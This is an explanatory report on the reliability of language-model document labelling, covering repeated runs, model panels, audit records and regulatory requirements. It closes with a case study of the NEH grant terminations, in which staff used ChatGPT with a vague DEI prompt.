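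Changing the prompt worked for more models. Nakamura and colleagues switched six parts of the prompt on and off to make 64 versions. For every model except Mistral 7B, the labels varied significantly more between versions on texts that had divided the coders. Perhaps a model that always interprets an unclear sentence the same way under one prompt interprets it differently under another.

Repeated runs can also show which questions are vague. When Long and colleagues had a model answer their 17 questions about medical education papers twice, the model usually agreed less with people on the questions it answered less consistently (a correlation of 0.85). A team could use this to find weak questions before anyone labels a document by hand. However, pooling five runs of the small model GPT-4o-mini did not significantly improve its agreement with people.

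If many split votes concern the same kind of passage, the agency should revise the rubric before it pays for more runs. For one of the 14 studies that supplied the texts, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and chance-corrected agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the coders, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

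### A protocol for repeated annotation

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, set out a full procedure for researchers who use models to label business documents. It divides the causes of unstable labels into five groups and suggests quick tests for each, including these:

| Source of variation | Test |
|---|---|
| Vague concept or rubric | Compare the model with experts on a small sample |
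| Wording and layout of the prompt | Paraphrase the question and swap the order of the options |
| The model's own tendencies | Compare models from different families |
| Reading the label out of the answer | Count invalid answers |
| Software, versions and ways of combining labels | Rerun a fixed set of documents after any change |

For a single label, the protocol requires at least three wordings of the prompt with ten runs each on one model, or 30 requests per document. It recommends three to five wordings, 20 runs and two models, or 120 to 200 requests per document. Even the minimum would take 300,000 requests for the agency's corpus, so this design makes more sense for a pilot sample.

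Under the protocol, if kappa between models is below 0.6, researchers should also replace the simple vote with a method such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates each model's error rates and weights its votes accordingly. If kappa between prompts or models is below 0.4, they should send the cases to people or redesign the task. Two people should also review near-ties independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements.

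These thresholds are reasonable rules of thumb, but they suit some labels better than others. Kappa depends on how common a label is, so the same flip rate could pass for a common label and fail for a rare one. Dawid–Skene can also make results worse when models share errors, because it tends to treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

The experiments behind the protocol are less convincing than its advice. Camuffo and colleagues report that small design choices shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points, but they measured these shifts on a single pair of business descriptions. The largest shift came from telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder, which arguably changes the question. Rewording meant to preserve the meaning still shifted results by up to 28 points.

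The protocol advises against using model labels at all for individual decisions with serious legal, ethical or material consequences, such as hiring. Withdrawing a programme's funds could well be such a decision, so a person should read the report first, even if every run agrees.

### Several runs or several models

Different models share errors too, so a panel of them doesn't give fully independent opinions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote still missed many of these because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

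Extra voters add less and less information when their errors are correlated. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that any number of voters carries at most as much information as 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the agency's invented example, ρ between runs is 0.62, so even an unlimited number of runs is worth only about 1.6 independent readings. The ten small judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had a ρ of 0.21, for a limit of 4.8. Their three leading models had a ρ of 0.56, for a limit of 1.8, only slightly above the 1.6 from rerunning the agency's one model.

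Adding models beyond the first few helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models contributed only about two independent votes on three language tasks. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with weaker models that made different errors, which raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Gains that small might not carry over to other documents.

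More independent votes don't guarantee a better result. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of independent votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% without the small models.

A panel of models may be more useful for finding doubtful reports than for labelling them. Among the 13 models that Nakamura and colleagues used, pairs of models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the coders were unanimous and about 24% of the time where the coders split. Chance-corrected agreement with individual coders was 0.07 higher for the models' majority vote than for the average model.

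Another option is a cascade, which *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) describes as querying models one after another in a fixed order. An agency could start with a cheap model and send only uncertain reports to an expensive one, but it would need to know which reports are uncertain. When Ding used a model's agreement with itself to decide when to switch models, always using the mid-sized model worked better.

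A second model can also check the first one's labels. Gupta and colleagues found in early trials that a model often agreed with its own earlier decision, so they had a different model reconsider every report labelled "not a bug". Across six versions of their process, this corrected 55 wrong labels but changed 41 correct labels to wrong ones.

### A rule for 10,000 reports

An agency could combine these methods as follows:

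1. Send the 200 reports that have reference labels five times each, and count how often unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes are wrong. If unanimous votes are often wrong, revise the rubric or change the model before continuing.
2. Send every report in the corpus three times, and accept the label if all three runs agree.
3. Send the remaining reports twice more, and accept the label if four of the five runs agree.
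4. Have a person read the others and choose "yes", "no" or "cannot determine".
5. Have people check 300 randomly chosen reports from those whose labels the agency accepted.

With the same invented numbers as before, all three runs would agree on 8,800 reports. Two more runs would settle 624 of the other 1,200 and leave 576 for people. If the reviewers make no mistakes, this rule compares with simpler ones as follows:

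| Rule | Requests | Reports people review | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10,000 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Majority of five runs | 50,000 | 0 | 990 |
| Three runs, then two more for split votes | 32,400 | 576 | 800 |
| Three runs, with review of every split vote | 30,000 | 1,200 | 670 |

The 32,400 requests would cost about $9,700 at about 30 cents each, the price in Suzuki's test of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Luna would cost less than $100 but would probably produce more split votes. The pilot adds 1,000 requests, or about $300 at Astra's price.

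Human review costs more than running the model. Suppose half of the 576 reviews take ten minutes, because a quotation from one of the "yes" runs clearly describes consultation, and the rest take 90 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the whole report. The reviews take 480 hours, and checking 300 accepted labels takes another 450. At $50 an hour, those 930 hours cost $46,500, which brings the total to about $57,000 with the more expensive model. Having people read all 10,000 reports would take 15,000 hours and cost $750,000.

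The reviews are a good use of staff time, because about 184 of the 576 reports would have had a wrong majority label, compared with about 69 in a random sample of the same size. The random checks are still necessary, because the roughly 800 remaining errors are all among the labels the agency accepted. With about 26 errors in the sample of 300, the agency could estimate that between 6% and 12% of its accepted labels are wrong. Without these checks, it might assume that the stable labels were nearly all correct.

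"Cannot determine" should have a narrow definition. Under the agency's rubric, a report that never mentions consultation is a "no". "Cannot determine" is for illegible scans and for sentences such as "Residents of two villages said they preferred the eastern site", which leaves open whether anyone asked them. Camuffo and colleagues recommend giving the model such an option as well. The agency could send every report the model labels this way to a reviewer, which would take about 83 hours per 100 reports.

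These reports also affect the total. Suppose the agency ends up with 2,100 "yes" labels and 150 reports marked "cannot determine". Leaving out the 150 gives 21.3% but assumes that unclear reports describe consultation as often as clear ones. Nakamura and colleagues propose a range that avoids this assumption by counting all the unclear texts first as "no" and then as "yes". Here the range is 21% to 22.5%.

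Some accepted reports will be ambiguous too, so the people who check the 300 accepted labels should also record whether another label would be defensible. If they find six such reports, about 190 of the accepted reports are probably ambiguous, and the range should be nearly two percentage points wider.

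## Records, change control and responsibility for decisions

A programme that loses its funding may ask a year later why its report was graded "no". By then the provider may have retired the model, and the person who reviewed the report may have left. Whether the agency can answer depends on how it handled variation between runs and which records it kept.

### Four ways to handle variation

The strictest approach allows no variation. Suzuki argues that a system preparing assessments for regulated work should return identical bytes whenever the documents, questions and configuration are the same. An auditor could then regenerate an old grade and see the same passages and prompt that the reviewer saw. If the agency changed its model and reran everything, it would know that the new model had caused every difference. The agency would also save money when documents change, because only grades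 whose retrieved passages changed would need a new model call.

Suzuki's employer sells such a system, but these advantages are real. The main objection is that the requirement restricts the choice of model, in practice to open-weight models on known hardware, because none of the fourteen commercial deployments he tested returned identical output for all 70 prompts. If the best repeatable model were right on 85% of reports and a less consistent commercial one on 88%, the agency would accept 300 extra wrong grades in 10,000 to get repeatability. The guarantee also lasts only as long as the hardware. EU rules require makers of medical devices to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, or 15 for implants, and Suzuki concedes that a given type of GPU may not be available for that long.

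A second approach is to store every output and accept that another run might differ. The stored copy preserves the output on which the reviewer based the decision, whatever model produced it and whatever has happened to that model since. Suzuki objects that a stored copy can't show whether the system would still produce the same grade, or which later changes would alter it. A more basic objection, which the programme could raise, is that the stored output may be the less common answer, such as a "no" that the model gives on only 40% of runs. Staff could also rerun a report until they liked the result and save only the last run, so the log has to include every run.

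The agency could instead measure consistency and accuracy on samples and correct its totals with human labels. This is the cheapest way to answer a question about the whole corpus, and Suzuki agrees that statistical consistency is enough for such questions. But it is of little use to an individual programme, because an average flip rate doesn't show whether that programme's grade would change in a second run.

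The fourth option is to replace repeated model calls with a fixed trained classifier, as the Stockholm Environment Institute did for sorting its summaries. Such a classifier takes little compute to run, is small enough to archive, and always produces the same category from the same input numbers. However, it needs labelled examples, and a new rubric requires new labels and new training. It also makes only the classification step repeatable. The institute's summaries still come from a language model, so extracting them again could change the classifier's input. Even the embeddings can vary slightly, which could change the category of a summary close to the boundary between two categories.

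For a claim about the whole collection, such as the share of reports that describe consultation, the agency should measure the grading errors and correct for them. A fixed classifier is a good alternative if the agency will ask the same question every year. Neither approach requires a language model that gives identical outputs on every run.

To make a decision about one programme, the agency needs the stored output and a person who reads the report. Getting identical outputs from repeated runs would help the agency trace the effects of later changes, but a person would still need to read the report, because a repeatable grade can be wrong.

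### What to record

Suzuki's pipeline keeps a manifest, which lists the components and settings that can change an output apart from the documents and questions. The agency's record needs this and the inputs, plus an account of what people did with the result:

| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Original file, version and extracted text | The Veterans Affairs tool read outdated versions of some contracts |
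| Rubric and prompt | Version of each, and the full text sent | Shows whether software cut the report short |
| Model and route | Model name in the response, and the provider or cloud platform | Google redirected requests for one model to another |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level and output limit, including any setting the provider rejected or ignored | The requested setting may have had no effect |
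| Hardware, if self-hosted | GPU model, driver, server software and its scheduling settings | Each can change a label |
| Output | Every response, including failures and repeats | Reveals reruns until someone liked the answer |
| Evidence | Each quotation and its place in the file | Lets a reviewer check it against the original |
| Review | Who decided, when, what they saw and why they agreed or disagreed | Shows who was responsible |

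Suzuki separates the model's stored assessment from the expert's recorded judgement. The distinction is useful because a single field called "final grade" can't show whether a reviewer agreed with the model or never looked.

An agency must also be able to show that nobody edited the record later. Suzuki's software writes every run to a hash-chained ledger. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. This makes edits detectable, but it can't reveal a run that nobody logged.

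### Testing a change against ordinary variation

If the provider announces that it will retire the agency's model, the agency will want to know whether the replacement grades reports differently. To find out, it needs to run the old model twice and the new model once on the same random sample of reports. One run of each isn't enough, because about 8% of labels would differ even if the two models behaved identically.

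With only two labels, whenever the three runs on a report don't all agree, exactly one is the odd one out. If the new model behaves like the old one, the new run should be the odd one in a third of these cases. Suppose the agency tests 700 reports, the runs disagree on 100, and the new run is the odd one out on 50. The expected number is 33, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 4.7

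A count of 50 or more would occur less than once in 1,000 tests if nothing had changed, so the new model almost certainly grades differently. The agency should make the two old runs on different days. Otherwise it might mistake a day-to-day shift, like the one Suzuki saw in Gemini 3.8 Flash, for an effect of the new model.

The next step is to check whether the total changes. Suppose the new run differs from the first old run on 75 reports, with 50 changing from "yes" to "no" and 25 from "no" to "yes". The total falls by 25 reports, or 3.6 percentage points. If changes in each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time. The agency would therefore have to regrade last year's reports with the new model, or correct both years with human labels, before comparing the two years.

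None of this shows which model is better, but staff can compare the models' accuracy by reading only the 75 reports where the labels differ, without knowing which model gave which label. This is enough because exactly one label is right on each of the 75, and the models are either both right or both wrong on each of the other 625. If the new model is right on 45 and the old one on 30, the new one is 2.1 points more accurate in this sample, though a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time if the models were equally accurate. At 90 minutes a report, reading the 75 takes about 113 hours, compared with 1,050 for the whole sample.

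The test works only if the agency can still run the old model or has already stored two runs. Suzuki notes that providers retire hosted models on months' notice, so it makes sense to store a second run for a sample of reports while the model is in use. The stored runs can also help detect a change the provider never announced.

If a system gives byte-identical output on repeated runs, one run before a change and one after it are enough to list the differences. The list may be long, and Suzuki warns that a listed difference is not necessarily meaningful and that an unchanged grade may still need review.

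### What the rules require

Suzuki reviewed the rules for medical products, which are unusually strict about records, and concluded that they don't require byte-level reproducibility. This conclusion is more believable because he would benefit commercially if the rules did require it.

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets rules for electronic records that other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require companies to keep. Companies must validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance", make altered records detectable, and keep audit trails. For an AI-assisted assessment, Suzuki treats the expert's judgement as the relevant record. The FDA has used discretion in enforcing Part 11 since 2003. Separate rules require device makers to validate the software in their quality systems for its intended use, and to revalidate it when it changes.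 A company could meet these requirements with a system whose output wording varies, if it had shown that the variation didn't matter for the intended use.

The closest thing to a requirement for identical outputs is the draft Annex 22, which would add rules on artificial intelligence to the EU's guidelines for manufacturing medicines. The version released for consultation in July 2025 covers only "models with a deterministic output" and excludes large language models from critical uses. Under that wording, a large language model would be excluded from critical uses even if its outputs were repeatable. The text was still not final in October 2026, and its drafting group had discussed allowing generative models under a risk-based approach.

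The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events and to perform "consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". They must therefore keep a steady level of performance, but they don't have to give the same answer on every run. After amendments in July 2026, these duties apply from 2028 to medical devices that need assessment by an independent body. Suzuki cites the Act only by analogy. An agency that grades programme reports would first have to establish whether its own system counts as high-risk.

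Regulators are starting to ask directly about repeated runs. In 2026 papers on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA and its Japanese counterpart both listed reproducibility across runs as a property to evaluate. Neither paper is final guidance, and asking for reproducibility to be evaluated is a weaker demand than requiring it to be perfect.

### Guidance from evaluation offices

Offices that evaluate development programmes do work much more like the agency's. In May 2025, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group and the evaluation office of the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) published joint guidance on testing language models. For classification, they compare the model's labels with human ones and keep the documents used to refine a prompt out of the final test. For summaries, which often have no single right answer, they assess whether the text is faithful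 to its source, relevant and coherent.

The group sets no universal pass mark, and its thresholds for a first literature search (a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60) show why. If 100 publications are relevant, a model with those scores flags 125, 75 relevant and 50 not. People will read all 125 anyway, so the 50 irrelevant ones only add reading time, but the 25 missed publications may never be found. If the agency used a model with the same scores to count programmes that met a target, it would report 125 when the true number was 100. The group's classification measures, which also include accuracy and F1, don't capture run-to-run variation, so an agency following the guidance would have to add a test for it.

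*Quality first* describes the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's later strategy, which focuses more on who controls the use of AI. The strategy sets up an AI Review Board and requires specific protocols for new or high-risk applications. Evaluators may decide not to use AI for very sensitive material, such as interviews with vulnerable people. Reports are to disclose the model, how the team validated it, and its accuracy. Analysts and data scientists also get a formal role in governance, because managers often know too little of the details to check the work themselves. These commitments are sensible, but the strategy gives no evidence on whether they catch more errors.

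The strategy also warns about the grounding gap. Without careful selection of sources, an AI system may give promotional claims the same weight as evidence that evaluators have confirmed from several sources. A log of the model's settings would not reveal this problem.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, museums, archives and books. In early April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In the resulting lawsuits, Judge McMahon reconstructed the termination process from emails, spreadsheets and testimony (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

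NEH staff had first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Two DOGE employees with no experience in government or in awarding grants, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists, including one called "Craziest Grants".

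Fox then turned to the grants that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh read none of the grant applications.

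ChatGPT answered "yes" for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, because sharing cultural heritage "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion". It also answered "yes" for an edition of the laws of classical Rome and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. Its reason for the last answer only summarised the project and added "#DEI".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but she cites no test of it, and the wording of the prompt is a simpler explanation. Almost any humanities project relates to culture or inclusion in some way, so the words "at all" make a "yes" likely. The prompt also asked for the label before the reason, so the model chose its answer before explaining it. These are mostly failures of the rubric and the input, and rerunning the prompt or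 checking quotations would have done little to fix them.

The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government terminated because the process had marked them as DEI. It terminated other, unmarked grants because the previous administration had awarded them.

The government's records were also poor. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. The termination letters cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, so recipients couldn't have learned of ChatGPT's use from them. When the court asked for the record behind the decision, the government produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more, including the prompts and spreadsheets, only after a court order in December 2025.

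### The ruling and what it decided

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the previous administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. DOGE also had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants.

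The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to that of lawyers who blame AI for invented citations in their court filings.

None of the three grounds depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong, so a perfectly accurate model would not have made the process lawful. The government had also argued that the court would have to check whether each grant's DEI label was correct. McMahon agreed that many labels were wrong but wrote, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox testified that its DEI label was right because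 the film focused on one race. Terminating the grant for that reason was unlawful even if the label was what he had intended.

For the same reason, the ruling doesn't establish how accurate an AI tool must be before an agency may rely on it. The plaintiffs also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the quality of the review would have been more natural to examine under that claim. McMahon didn't decide that claim because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear it.

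The judge ordered the government to rescind the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on July 6, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a plaintiff. It still had to comply during the appeal. The law firm Feldesman's summary, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), calls the decision an important precedent on government use of AI. But a district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the appeal could change it.

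### When reviewers rely on the label

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a person made the decision afterwards. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed the answers, and the government couldn't name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant.

Careful reviewers can also defer too much to a suggested label, which researchers call automation bias. Suzuki cites work showing that even experts are prone to it, including a study of radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. He doesn't know whether his own system's assessments help or bias the experts who review them.

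The agency has particular reason to worry about this with "no" labels, because confirming one can mean reading the whole report, while a quotation is often enough to confirm a "yes". Accepting a "no" without checking it is much easier, especially late in the day.

In the agency's voting example, people review 576 reports, and 184 of the majority labels are wrong. If reviewers see those labels and correct only 60% of the wrong ones, about 74 errors remain in reports that the agency believes a person has settled. Checking the review records for how many labels reviewers changed takes little effort and can reveal a serious problem. If they changed only 5% of the labels, or 29, at least 155 of the 184 errors remain.

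The agency can test reviewers more directly by putting some deliberately wrong labels into the review queue and correcting them afterwards. If reviewers catch 26 out of 40, their detection rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%. The agency can also hide the model's label until the reviewer has entered their own. This takes longer because the reviewer can't start from the model's quotation. It may be practical only for decisions with serious consequences and for a random sample of the rest.

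Reviewers also need the authority to change the outcome. On April 1, 2025, McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when its stated rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The agency's record should therefore name the person who had the power to decide, even if someone else signs the letter.
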